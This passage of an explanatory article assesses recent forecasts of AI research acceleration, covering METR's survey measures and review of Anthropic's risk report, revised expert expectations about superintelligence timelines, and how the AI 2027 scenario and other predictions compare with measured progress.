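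Surveys about acceleration have a similar problem defining progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with the same institute, needed a measure that would work across very different generations of models. The researchers rejected the usual measure, how well a model predicts text, because it misses the gains from reasoning training. They instead asked people to imagine a panel of experts judging how much more economic value one model has than another. This measure covers far more than easily checked tasks, but it relies on judgment and can't be read directly from data.

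### How the forecasts have done

Recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's range starts at 1.3, and Greenblatt has said he was seriously wrong. The METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Because of the report, Greenblatt now thinks superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely than he did before, and Shlegeris puts the chance that a company will build it within a year at about one in three.

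In its August risk report, Anthropic said its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR got a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, so the statement was narrowly true, but METR thinks the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold of two years of progress in one. Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

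*AI 2027* has been too slow on the speed-up of AI research and too fast on the length of tasks AI can complete. In the scenario, AI research doesn't reach the speed-up that METR found until early 2027, so on METR's estimate events are a few months ahead of the scenario. The scenario also had AI completing, by about now, tasks that take people months. Those tasks are more than 100 times the length that Naam found in companies' own work, though part of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of hours.

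The Forecasting Research Institute concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those results can't yet test the 2050 date, because an expert could be wrong about benchmark scores and still be right that some occupations will resist AI for decades. Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid also underestimated progress.

Ord's forecast of a slowdown is harder to grade because it covers 2027 and later. Anthropic's scores have not supported the forum post that said growth might slow in 2026, though they don't measure time horizons. If time horizons and the public index both keep their present pace through 2027 while reinforcement learning takes up a large part of training budgets, Ord's argument will have failed its first test.
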